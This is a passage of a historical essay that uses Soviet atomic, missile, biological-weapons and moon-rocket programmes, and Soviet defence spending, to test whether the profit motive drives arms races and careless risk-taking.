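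In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to that commission, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. He based his plan on an earlier American report that had deliberately left out enforcement. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no country be able to veto them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up its bombs only after the authority could prevent any other state from building one.

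The Soviet government refused to give up its veto and objected that the plan did not ban the bomb. The Americans had sent most of their soldiers home and feared the Soviet army in Europe, so they would not disarm without controls they trusted. The Soviet delegation abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to the US Department of Energy's history (OSTI, *International Control*).

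The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its work while the Americans still had bombs, which is the worst outcome for either kind of state in the earlier table. If the Americans had disarmed first, they would have run a similar risk. That risk was real, because Kurchatov had started his first reactor six days before the vote and Stalin kept it secret.

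This fits the coordination explanation, but Stalin might have rejected any plan, however well designed. The introduction to the Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin did not want an agreement, better inspections would not have been enough to secure one. Either way, the obstacles on the Soviet side did not include an arms company protecting its sales.

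### Which claims about profit the case affects

The Soviet bomb is mainly evidence about whether a race requires the profit motive. It strongly suggests that a state can race without private firms of its own. But the decision on the hydrogen bomb shows how much Soviet choices depended on American ones, which gives some support to the weaker claim that at least one rival must be capitalist.

The case is weaker evidence on whether markets speed up races. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Stalin's order, which is quick for a ruined country, so the absence of profit did not prevent a fast programme. But Soviet scientists had a tested design to copy, and the American bomb also came from a government project, so we can learn little about the effect of markets by comparing the two programmes.

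The Soviet evidence makes it implausible that profit was the main cause of the Soviet side of this race. Assessing the American side would require separate evidence about why the United States built its bombs and kept adding to them after 1945.

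## Accidents and hidden risks in Soviet weapons programmes

People who blame profit for dangerous races often also argue that profit makes developers careless. Lovely argued that firms tend to pass risks on to other people, while governments are more likely to pay to reduce them. The Soviet Union should be a favourable case for this argument, because the state owned the weapons plants, the hospitals and most of the surrounding farmland, and so would bear much of the cost of an accident.

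### Mayak and the Techa river

The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from the works in the Urals now called Mayak. Its chemical plant separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, which left large amounts of radioactive liquid. The plant produced its first batch of plutonium concentrate in February 1949, and that year the managers began discharging the liquid into the Techa, a small river. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, a study of women from the riverside villages, gives the total as 76 million cubic metres of waste containing about 2.75 million curies of radioactivity. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, date about 98% of the radioactivity to between December 1949 and November 1951.

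About 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream, and they drank and cooked with the water. The historian Kate Brown, interviewed in Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), explains that the plant had temporarily run out of storage tanks and that nobody told the villagers about the dumping. Most of the dumping came after the first bomb test in August 1949, so the hurry to carry out that test cannot explain it. But the government still wanted more bombs, and shutting the plant until it had enough tanks would have meant making less plutonium.

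The authorities began restricting the use of river water in 1951, and between 1953 and 1960 they moved about 7,500 people away. By then the villagers had received most of their radiation. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, whereas people typically receive two or three a year from natural sources. Nobody can give an exact death toll, since a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer. Soviet doctors examined the villagers every year and opened a file on each new baby, but the state kept the findings secret.

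In September 1957 the cooling system failed on a tank of high-level waste at Mayak, and the tank exploded. It released 740 petabecquerels (about 20 million curies), according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people from the nearby closed city. That was seven times as much as all the dumping in the Techa. About 90% of it fell close to the site. The wind spread the rest over a strip about 300 kilometres long, where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 of them, some within ten days and others only after months. A cooling failure suggests poor maintenance or monitoring more than a rush to meet a deadline.

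Waste from Mayak escaped again in 1967, when a lake the plant used as a dump partly dried out and wind carried its sediment as far as 75 kilometres. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl note in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (2025) that information about all these releases became public only around the end of the Cold War.

### The R-16 explosion

A deadline contributed much more directly to the deaths at the Tyuratam missile range in Kazakhstan on 24 October 1960. Mikhail Yangel's design bureau had developed a new intercontinental missile, the R-16. Yangel and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, hoped to present the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with a successful first flight by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Yangel sent the first missile to the range in September with many technical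 problems unsolved.

The launch crew fuelled the missile on 23 October and found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers judged acceptable. An electrical fault then burst the wrong set of membranes and let corrosive propellant into the engine lines. The missile now had to fly within two days, and the crew had no procedure for draining it. The head of the range later claimed that his team had proposed draining it anyway, but that their superiors refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that nobody would have time for such things in a nuclear war.

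The launch was delayed again the next day, and officials in Moscow called at least twice to ask when the missile would fly. Nedelin drove to the pad and sat down within 20 metres of it. Safety rules required everyone who was not needed to leave before fuelling, but the officers who should have enforced them were his subordinates. Technicians had already switched on the missile's batteries when someone noticed that a sequencing device was in the wrong position. Resetting it opened a valve that ignited the second-stage engine, directly above the first stage's full fuel tank.

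About 250 people were near the missile. The official list recorded 74 deaths on the pad, 16 of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies, for a total of 92. Nedelin was among the dead, but Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette.

The investigators blamed the design of the control system and the managers' overconfidence. They punished nobody and recommended resuming the tests in November. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to say the same about their relatives. At first, officials would not even tell the local hospital which chemicals had poisoned its patients. The Soviet press did not publish the real story until 1989.

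No one on the launch pad stood to profit, but Yangel and Nedelin wanted to please Khrushchev, and that seems to have worked much as a bonus for early delivery would have. Soviet engineers later skipped tests on the N1 moon rocket as well. Nedelin was sitting beside the R-16, so he must have badly underestimated the danger. His case does not fit well with the usual argument about profit, which is that developers take risks because other people will suffer.

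### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology base in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, attribute the leak to maintenance staff who did not replace a vent filter, an explanation that came from people involved in the Soviet programme. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that someone had removed a clogged filter and the machines then ran for several hours without one. There is no sign that a deadline was involved.

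Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He doubted the American theory of a leak and still called the Soviet explanation plausible in 1988. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992 and 1993, once the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews. They worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the daytime in the week of 2 April and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, with Compound 19 at its northern end. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training at an army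 base inside the strip, starting on 2 April. From that date until the first recorded illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Livestock also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19.

The evidence for an airborne leak is very strong, but the amount is disputed. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped. American weapons specialists thought the leak must have been pounds. A small leak could have come from defensive research, which the 1972 convention allows, whereas a leak of pounds would suggest a weapons factory. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, said that the base had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. The death toll is also uncertain. The usual minimum is 68, witnesses put it at about 105, and some early reports claimed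 a thousand.

Secrecy may have increased the number of deaths. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak, and at least 21 people had died by then, according to the dates that Meselson and colleagues collected. Doctors might have saved some of these people if the army had alerted hospitals at once, though it isn't clear how soon anyone at the base knew that spores had escaped. Even after the diagnosis, health officials put up posters warning people about uninspected meat.

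### Biopreparat and whether it was a race

By 1979 the United States had given up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning them. Yet in April 1974 the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines but existed mainly to develop biological weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, and some of its factories could make either civilian products or weapons. Compound 19 belonged to the army, but Biopreparat worked alongside bases like it.

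The accident did not persuade the government to stop. Boris Yeltsin, the local party chief in 1979 and later president of Russia, said the defence minister had received an order to scrap the Sverdlovsk production facilities, but that the laboratories moved to another region. The government also set up a plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan. The plant could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to Wampler and Blanton, and used a strain three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk.

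It is hard to call this an arms race in the ordinary sense, because only one side was building weapons. But Soviet officials may have thought they were in one. Alibek has said that he and his colleagues did not believe the American renunciation and assumed that the work had continued in secret. The convention had no inspectors who could have corrected them. However, Alibek joined Biopreparat after its creation, so he cannot say at first hand what its founders believed, and his account is also a convenient justification for his own work.

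A state that wants only safety or one that wants superiority, the two kinds in the earlier table, could have built Biopreparat. The programme's size and secrecy are some evidence against the safety motive, since a government that wants to deter an attack usually lets the other side know that it can retaliate. But the Soviet Union had signed a ban on such weapons, so it could hardly reveal them even if it had built them out of fear.

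In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, said that some of the earlier work at Sverdlovsk had been defensive. According to him, a workshop there had copied small American biological bombs to learn how their clouds would spread. That may be true, but it would not explain a factory able to make hundreds of tons of anthrax. He still denied that the base had caused the outbreak.

The programme does not fit the profit explanation well. No Soviet firm was selling the weapons, and the United States, the capitalist rival, had publicly given them up. The coordination explanation fits better if Soviet leaders acted out of fear, because a ban without inspection gave them little reason to trust the other side. If they simply wanted an advantage, they would have continued even with proof that the Americans had stopped.

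### Hanford and the part played by ownership

The American plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, can be compared with the Soviet programme to see whether a market economy handled similar work better. The federal government owned and funded the site, but private companies ran it, first DuPont and then General Electric. Profit was not the main attraction for DuPont, whose wartime contract covered its costs and added a fee of one dollar.

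Brown compares Hanford with Mayak in her book *Plutopia*. She told Carnegie Council that each site released about 350 million curies, nearly four times as much as Chernobyl, mostly during normal operation rather than in accidents. Crosscut's *The bomb and the explosion of U.S. suburbs* (2013), an earlier article on her work, gives a lower figure, evidently meant to be 200 million for each site. These totals are hard to check. The Techa dumping and the 1957 explosion together released about 23 million curies, so most of her total for Mayak must have come from other sources, perhaps waste that the plant put into open lakes. Her claim that both sites released waste on purpose is much more certain than either total.

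At its peak, Hanford released 19,000 curies a day into the Columbia River, while Mayak averaged about 4,000 a day into the Techa during the worst period there. These totals alone don't show which site's discharges were more dangerous, because the Columbia diluted its waste in far more water, and because some radioactive substances decay within hours while others lodge in people's bones for years.

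Both governments also gave the dirtiest jobs to people with little power to refuse. Mayak used soldiers and prisoners, and Hanford used soldiers and migrant workers, many of them from minorities. Permanent employees had safer jobs and lived in comfortable, subsidized towns. Brown thinks the comfort helped keep them quiet. She found only one whistle-blower at Mayak in four decades, a KGB agent, and none at Hanford before the 1980s. The Wilson Center reports that the people of Ozersk, Mayak's closed city, voted to keep their fences and guards even after the Soviet Union collapsed.

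We can't tell from these cases which system had more accidents for the amount of work it did. To compare them, we would need to know how much plutonium each site made, how many missiles each country fuelled and how much anthrax each handled, as well as every accident that happened. Secrecy hid many of the accidents, and probably not equally on both sides. Historians also pick out the worst disasters, so the known cases are a poor sample. The profit motive could still raise the rate of accidents, but serious ones clearly happen without it.

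Deadlines explain the R-16 explosion well and the Techa contamination partly, but they do little to explain a missing filter at Sverdlovsk or four decades of dumping at Hanford. Secrecy is common to all the cases, but it explains why people kept drinking contaminated water better than why a cooling system failed. Lack of accountability probably explains the most, since it covers both the decision to take a risk and the failure to correct it. Nedelin's subordinates could not order him off the pad, and the Techa villagers could not sue Mayak or read about it in a newspaper.

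Ownership still matters in one respect, because the Soviet state controlled the courts and the press as well as the plants, so hardly anyone outside it could force a change. The US government owned Hanford and also judged its safety, but American newspapers and courts were independent. They were slow to help, and Hanford's secrets came out only a few years before Mayak's.

The secrecy continued after the command economy ended. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and researchers used atmospheric models to trace it to the southern Urals. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* recounts that Russian authorities repeatedly denied that Mayak, which is still state-owned, was involved.

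## Rival design bureaus and the N1 moon rocket

Several chief designers, all working for the state, competed to lead the Soviet moon programme of the 1960s, whereas the Soviet bomb project had one head, Beria, and no competitor inside the country. Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had built Sputnik and its rocket, planned a giant rocket called the N1 to take cosmonauts to the moon. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, refused to build the engines Korolev wanted for it. Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer, tried to replace the N1 with a rocket of his own. The N1 flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time.

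### Competition between state bureaus

In *Fighting Each Other* (2014), the historian Asif Siddiqi describes how the bureaus competed. Two or more of them would submit designs for a new weapon, and the armed forces were supposed to choose the one that best met their needs. Siddiqi calls this a "quasi-market" because the buyers had a choice of sellers, even though the state owned all the sellers.

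Much depended on the Military-Industrial Commission, which the government set up in December 1957 to coordinate the ministries that made weapons. Its leaders were veterans of the missile industry who were on good terms with the missile designers but knew little about space, so they struggled to compare a modest spy satellite from Korolev with a winged, ion-powered Mars ship from Chelomei.

Designers therefore looked for patrons. After one of Korolev's missiles carried a live nuclear warhead to its target in a 1956 test, he could telephone Khrushchev directly. Yangel, the designer of the R-16, worked in Dnepropetrovsk, where the future Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been a party secretary. Chelomei hired Khrushchev's son Sergei as an engineer. Lindroos writes in *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program*, a compilation of research, that Chelomei soon had the biggest project budget of any bureau.

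The designers had no shares to gain from, but the size of a bureau, and often its existence, depended on a steady supply of large contracts. Success also brought personal rewards. After Sputnik, Khrushchev gave country houses to six chief designers, and in 1958 the Academy of Sciences elected thirteen rocket designers as members. Like American companies bidding for a contract, the designers exaggerated what their systems could do and how soon they would be ready. They also warned that the Americans were ahead and that only their own bureau could catch up.

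Losing a contest did not always end a project. The loser could appeal to another patron or offer the same design to another customer, and the state, not the bureau, paid for the extra work. The Commission often approved several proposals for the same missile or spacecraft job because it feared offending powerful patrons. Lindroos adds that rival bureaus built hardware before the leadership had decided which craft would fly.

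### The quarrel over propellants

Korolev and Glushko had worked together since the early 1930s. During Stalin's purges the authorities forced each to denounce the other and imprisoned both. Korolev became Glushko's deputy in a prison camp for engineers. They later cooperated on the R-7, the missile that launched Sputnik. By the end of the 1950s they were quarrelling about late engines and which propellants to use.

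A rocket carries a fuel and an oxidizer, the substance that makes the fuel burn. For the N1, Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which give more push for their weight than the propellants Glushko preferred. But liquid oxygen has to stay extremely cold, and early versions of the R-7 missile took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a fuel called UDMH. Both are very poisonous, but they can stay in a missile's tanks for long periods and ignite on contact with each other. Engines that used them suited Glushko's most important customer, the armed forces, who wanted missiles they could fire at very short notice.

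In July 1962 a commission of scientists, engineers and officers spent two weeks on the dispute. Its chairman was Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences. Korolev estimated that oxygen engines would cost 8.1 million roubles to develop, against 18.9 million for Glushko's type, and that each launch would cost 0.25 million instead of 2 million. Glushko answered that Korolev was underestimating the cost of keeping oxygen cold. He also warned that large oxygen engines tended to burn unevenly and shake themselves apart, as one of his own had done on the test stand in the early 1950s. Korolev replied that a new, more efficient type of engine would avoid the problem.

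Both men also cited American practice. Glushko pointed out that the Americans were switching their missiles to nitrogen tetroxide, and Korolev claimed that 95% of American work on rocket engines used liquid oxygen. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a missile, unlike a moon rocket, has to be ready to launch at once.

The commission voted unanimously for Korolev, but Glushko still refused to make oxygen engines. Khrushchev tried and failed to reconcile the two men at his country house in 1963. The work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer in Kuibyshev who had never flown a rocket engine. Korolev had given him a contract in 1961 in case of trouble with Glushko.

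The engineering is hard to separate from the struggle for control. Glushko had experience of the problems he described, and his engines worked well in missiles. But in 1974 the government put him in charge of Korolev's old bureau, and he immediately proposed a series of giant rockets that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. Engine design had improved by then, which may explain part of the change, but he also no longer had to build the engines for somebody else's rocket.

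### Two moon programmes

Glushko took his engines to Chelomei, who was developing the UR-500, a large rocket later known as the Proton. It could not carry enough for a moon landing, but it could send a small spacecraft around the moon and back. Chelomei got approval to build the spacecraft.

The Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a Soviet moon landing on 3 August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had committed the United States to one. Lindroos reports that the Committee wanted Korolev to land one cosmonaut in 1967 or 1968. It also wanted Chelomei to fly two cosmonauts around the moon by October 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The two flights required different rockets and spacecraft, so the country now had two moon programmes.

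Chelomei lost his main patron two months later, when the party leadership removed Khrushchev. In October 1965 the new leaders gave Korolev the spacecraft for the flight around the moon but kept Chelomei's rocket. Siddiqi writes in his history for NASA that this compromise was probably not the most effective option, because it kept the two programmes apart. Korolev had wanted a single programme built around the N1, though Siddiqi notes that this would also have protected Korolev's own position.

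Chelomei and Glushko had not given up on the landing either. That same month they proposed a new rocket, the UR-700, which they said could still beat the Americans to the moon. The government funded it even though more than 500 organizations were already working on the N1. It did not cancel the UR-700 until 1968.

No cosmonaut ever flew around the moon. The Soviet spacecraft Zond 5 carried two tortoises around it in September 1968 and brought them back to Earth. Three American astronauts orbited the moon that December. By late January 1969, four of the nine launches in the Soviet programme had failed.

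### Building the N1

The N1's designers had to keep enlarging it. Lindroos gives its planned payload to Earth orbit as 40–50 tons in 1961 and 75 tons in 1962, when Khrushchev wanted it to launch an armed space station. By the end of 1964 the figure was 92 tons. Korolev had earlier planned to use three N1s to assemble a 200-ton craft in orbit for a Moon landing, but the new plan relied on one launch. Even with the larger rocket, the spacecraft was so close to the weight limit that engineers later proposed leaving an 18-kilogram visor and sighting instrument out of the lander.

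The designers increased the number of first-stage engines from 24 to 30 to lift the heavier load. The N1 that flew in 1969 weighed 2,772 tons, and its first stage produced about 4,590 tons of thrust. The American Saturn V could carry a much heavier payload, about 130 tons, partly because its upper stages burned liquid hydrogen.

Lindroos attributes the N1's large number of engines to the inexperience of Kuznetsov, who could develop only fairly weak ones in the time available. But Glushko's proposals would not obviously have reduced the number. In 1961 he argued that his propellants would make a first stage with 24 engines easier to control, so he too expected the N1 to need many.

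The builders never fired the complete first stage on the ground before launching it. Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, explains that they had no test stand large enough, and that building one would have taken too much time and money. Participants disagree about whether Korolev's bureau made the decision or the leadership imposed it. A senior engineer, Vladimir Vakhnichenko, later said that some earlier rockets had needed 40 or 50 launches before they "learned" to fly. The N1 was much too expensive to test that way.

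To compensate, Korolev's bureau used ground tests of the smaller second stage to predict how the first would behave, and it relied on an automatic control system called KORD. If an engine failed, KORD was supposed to shut down both that engine and the one opposite to keep the thrust balanced. Engineers picked six engines at random from each batch and test-fired two of them. If both passed, the other four could fly without being test-fired.

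The N1 was short of money partly because the Ministry of Defence, which paid for it, had little use for it. In 1964 Korolev's bureau received 23 million of the 45 million roubles it had requested, and Kuznetsov's received 20 million of 50 million. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, told air force officials in January 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the moon. Korolev tried to interest the military in ideas such as a belt of several hundred satellites that would watch the enemy and defend Soviet territory, but he admitted that some of his proposals might seem fantastic.

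The usual figure for the cost of the whole landing programme is 4.5 billion roubles. It comes from an essay by the journalist Sergei Leskov, which the government newspaper *Izvestiia* published in August 1989 after years of refusals by the censors. Siddiqi repeats the figure but does not break it down. Sergei Khrushchev recalled that in 1963 Korolev had told his father that a landing would cost 10–12 billion roubles. If both numbers are roughly right, the programme spent less than half of what Korolev thought it needed. We can't easily compare either number with American spending, because Soviet officials set the prices and the exchange rate.

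### Four failures

The first N1 took off on 21 February 1969. KORD mistakenly shut down two healthy engines around the time of ignition, but the other 28 had enough thrust to keep the rocket on course. Vibration then broke a small pipe, and hot gas leaked into the tail and started a fire. The fire burned through KORD's cables and caused a short circuit, and KORD shut down every remaining engine about 69 seconds into the flight. This is the official investigation's explanation, though other accounts differ about which pipe or engine failed first.

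| Launch (Moscow date) | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | All engines stopped after about 69 seconds | A fire in the tail damaged the engine control system |
| 3 July 1969 | The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad | An oxygen pump exploded, possibly after sucking in debris |
| 27 June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up within a minute | The engines' exhaust produced a twisting force that the steering could not correct |
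| 23 November 1972 | The rocket exploded after about 107 seconds | Disputed: either a faulty engine or a pressure surge when the six central engines shut down as planned |

A full ground test would probably have exposed KORD's weakness. Siddiqi considers the lack of such tests the main problem revealed by the first launch. A test stand might not have prevented the other failures, since loose debris might not have turned up in a test and the 1971 roll depended partly on how air and exhaust flowed around a moving rocket.

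The rivalry between the bureaus made these problems worse, but it did not cause all of them. Glushko's missile engines took up most of the time at the country's best engine test site, and Kuznetsov struggled to get access. Parallel projects also used money and skilled staff. But even a united programme would have depended on a military that did not want to go to the moon, and would have started years behind the Americans.

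The government suspended the N1 in 1974. Some of Kuznetsov's engines stayed in storage for decades until an American company bought several dozen of them. They powered successful launches of the American Antares rocket from 2013, but in 2014 one exploded and destroyed the rocket. So the basic design was good, but at least some of the engines were unreliable by the time they flew.

### How centralized was Soviet science?

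Siddiqi describes the N1 as a messy project in which designs were risky, engineers disagreed openly and officials could not settle their disputes. He uses it to argue against a common picture of Soviet "big science", or large state-funded research projects. Loren Graham, an American historian of Soviet science, had described it as highly centralized and as favouring orthodoxy over freedom. Siddiqi thinks historians have generalized too much from the atomic bomb project, which had nearly unlimited resources and little internal competition, and which he regards as the exception.

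Glushko's behaviour is strong evidence for this. He rejected the conclusion of an official commission, resisted the head of the government in person, and spent years trying to replace the N1. He could do this because the armed forces needed his missile engines, and officials hesitated to challenge a man with such important customers. According to Vasilii Mishin, who took over Korolev's bureau when Korolev died in 1966, the 500 organizations that worked on the N1 belonged to 26 government departments, and the Military-Industrial Commission had authority over only nine of those departments, so the project had to beg the others for help.

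The central government still controlled the money. The N1 stalled in early 1964 because the Ministry of Defence would not pay for it, and Korolev could not borrow from a bank or sell shares to keep it going. The leadership could also end a project, as it did in 1974. Siddiqi's argument therefore applies better to how the state carried out its decisions than to its power to make them.

One project cannot show how typical this rivalry was, and a historian interested in conflict is likely to choose a project full of it. Siddiqi names others with similar disputes, including Soviet missile defence and plans for Mars. Holloway also wrote in 1984 that bureaus commonly, though not always, competed to develop aircraft and missiles. The evidence seems good enough to reject the idea that Soviet weapons makers simply followed a single plan.

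### NASA and its contractors

The United States organized its moon programme in almost the opposite way. NASA, a government agency, had authority over the whole programme, but private companies built most of the equipment. In 1963 NASA signed contracts with North American Aviation for the main Apollo spacecraft and with Grumman for the lander. Both firms had competed for the work and expected to make money from it.

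The American and Soviet programs differed mainly in whether rival projects continued after a decision. In July 1962 NASA announced that one spacecraft would stay in orbit around the moon while another landed, and its contractors then worked to that plan. A company that lost the lander contract could not expect the government to pay for a second lander. In the Soviet Union, Glushko lost before the Keldysh commission that same month, but he was still getting money for a rival moon rocket several years later.

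The Americans had not always been so well organized. In 1957 the navy and the army had separate satellite projects, and the army launched the first American satellite only after the navy's rocket had failed. The government created NASA in 1958. Lindroos writes that Korolev proposed a major reorganization of the Soviet space programme in 1959, but that Khrushchev ignored it.

Siddiqi calls Apollo one of the most thoroughly ground-tested programmes in American space history. NASA, like Korolev, chose to fly every stage of its moon rocket live on the first launch, but it had already fired the stages on the ground. Using private contractors therefore did not prevent careful testing, though it did not guarantee safety either. A fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967.

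NASA had far more money, a clear goal from 1961 and a president who supported it in public, so it would be wrong to credit the American success to private ownership. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, told a meeting in early 1969 that the Soviet programme had fewer resources than the American one and spent them less rationally. We can't tell from the result how much each problem contributed to the Soviet defeat.

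### Profit or competition

Someone who blames profit for dangerous races could cite the N1 as evidence. The bureaus behaved much like firms, promising too much, guarding their customers and trying to ruin each other's projects. On this view, the Soviet government had let market competition back into its economy, with the same harmful results as under capitalism.

This is partly true, but it leaves little of the profit explanation. If bureaus without owners or shareholders can produce the same damage, private profit is not necessary for it, and abolishing private firms will not reliably prevent it. The designers wanted money for their bureaus, and some wanted fame or a flight to the planets, which was enough to make them compete hard. The critic could still object to competition itself, but that objection applies to state agencies as much as to companies.

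American competition also affected the Soviet bureaus. Korolev used Apollo's progress to argue for a landing, and tests were skipped partly to keep up with the Saturn V. Without a capitalist rival, the Soviet leadership might never have paid for the N1. But American competition does not explain why the bureaus fought each other instead of uniting against the Americans, as their leaders wanted.

The coordination explanation also fits imperfectly, because the bureaus, unlike rival states, had a common superior who could have ordered them to stop. In 1966 the government tried to control them by requiring designers to circulate a detailed technical plan for any new weapon system before approaching the top leaders. Chelomei and Glushko still kept their moon rocket project for another two years. A central authority that depends on competing designers for weapons and cannot judge their technical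 claims itself may be unable to stop the competition.

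## Soviet defence-industry interests and soft budgets

Soviet moon rocket designers competed for contracts much as firms do, although none of them owned shares. If the rest of the Soviet defence industry was as eager for contracts, that eagerness may have driven the arms race much as the profit motive would have.

### Ministries, managers and their allies

Nine ministries formed the core of the defence industry, each with its own factories and research institutes. Mark Harrison's *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003) traces the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the ministries, to the special committees that had run the nuclear, missile and radar projects after the war. The Commission's first head was Dmitrii Ustinov, who had managed arms production since 1941. He became defence minister in 1976, which put the industry's former boss in charge of its main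 customer. His successor at the Commission, Leonid Smirnov, stayed until 1985.

Hardly anyone outside this group could check what it spent. Two Soviet generals later wrote that only four men knew the true size of the military budget: the party leader, the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Gorbachev recalled that Ustinov controlled the information and that even other members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, were not supposed to question him about it.

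The industry also had allies among regional party officials. Boris Konoplev, for example, was the party chief of Perm, a major centre of arms production, and had known Ustinov for years. An official whose region depended on weapons orders had good reason to want more of them, just as American members of Congress defend the factories in their districts.

As in the bomb and moon projects, expansion brought managers scarce materials, staff and standing in Moscow. Success could even replace formal qualifications. Siddiqi notes in *Fighting Each Other* that Korolev received a doctorate in 1957 without having written a dissertation. Managers could receive these rewards whether or not a weapon was worth its cost.

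According to Siddiqi, the industrial ministries received 87% of the Soviet research and development budget by 1990, mostly for military work, and the Academy of Sciences and the universities shared the rest. This is weaker evidence of lobbying than it looks. We would expect industry to get most of the money in any country, because building and testing machines costs far more than academic research. The military share of the 87% would be more informative, but Siddiqi does not give it.

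### What the military cost

Analysts disagree about the share of Soviet national output that went to the military, which makes it hard to use as a measure of the industry's power. Harrison collected estimates for 1980 by the Soviet government, the CIA, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and two independent analysts, Dmitri Steinberg and William Lee, a former CIA employee who became a critic of the agency.

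| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as revised in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

The lowest figure was a deception. It covered little more than troop upkeep, because officials had moved weapons purchases and military research into the civilian budget. They wanted Soviet proposals for mutual cuts in military spending to look sincere.

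The CIA estimated Soviet military spending without using the published budget. It estimated how many tanks, missiles and soldiers the Soviet Union had, priced each item in dollars or roubles, and added up the results, so any weapon it missed or mispriced made the total wrong. Lee instead took the total output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted everything that seemed to go to civilian users, and treated the remainder as weapons. This method magnifies errors. If total output is 300 and civilian use is 240, the remainder is 60, and a 5% error in total output changes the remainder by 15, or a quarter.

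Analysts also disagreed about what to count as military spending. In 1989 the Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for a stronger defence, estimated that the Soviet military took 23–25% of GNP. It argued that other estimates left out most military research and pensions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. The group had an obvious interest in a high number, but its additions could still be correct.

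A report that bears Konoplev's signature puts spending in 1980 still higher, at 165.6 billion roubles, which would be about 27% of GNP. Harrison doubts that the report is authentic. It reached a British economist as an unsolicited photocopy in the early 1990s, and many of its entries are suspiciously exact percentages of the total. Harrison gave it 21 points out of 40 on four tests of authenticity.

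The hardest problem is that Soviet prices did not measure cost. Conscripts earned very little, and the state subsidized arms factories and their suppliers. One specialist whom Harrison quotes thought that a defence-ministry rouble bought three or four times as much machinery as a civilian rouble. In the contest model, this means the ministry had a low cost of effort.

Soviet leaders may not have known the true cost of defence. When Gorbachev wanted to publish an honest budget, a party official responsible for the defence industry suggested constructing a suitable figure from what Western countries spent. The Hoover Institution found this proposal in the papers of a Soviet arms negotiator. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the general staff, objected that the true figure was too low for anyone to believe. In May 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion roubles for that year, or 8.4%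 of GDP. CIA analysts thought the real total might be 130–160 billion and suspected that the government still did not know how large its hidden subsidies were. Harrison, in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, concludes that the new figures were probably better than a half-truth.

For Soviet defence spending in 1980, around 15% of GDP seems more plausible to us than 8%, because the lower figure leaves out much of the subsidy to the defence industry. But even 15% does not show that the industry had captured the state. The United States spent about 6% of its GDP on defence that year, so a rival with an economy half the size would have had to spend 12% to match it, regardless of its arms industry's influence.

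The Soviet defence industry did not always get faster growth. The CIA calculated that military spending rose more slowly between 1976 and 1982 than in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so the leadership could hold back the growth of the budget. The factories still stayed busy, as the forces bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles and more than 700 submarine missiles between 1976 and 1983.

### Soft budgets and the appetite for investment

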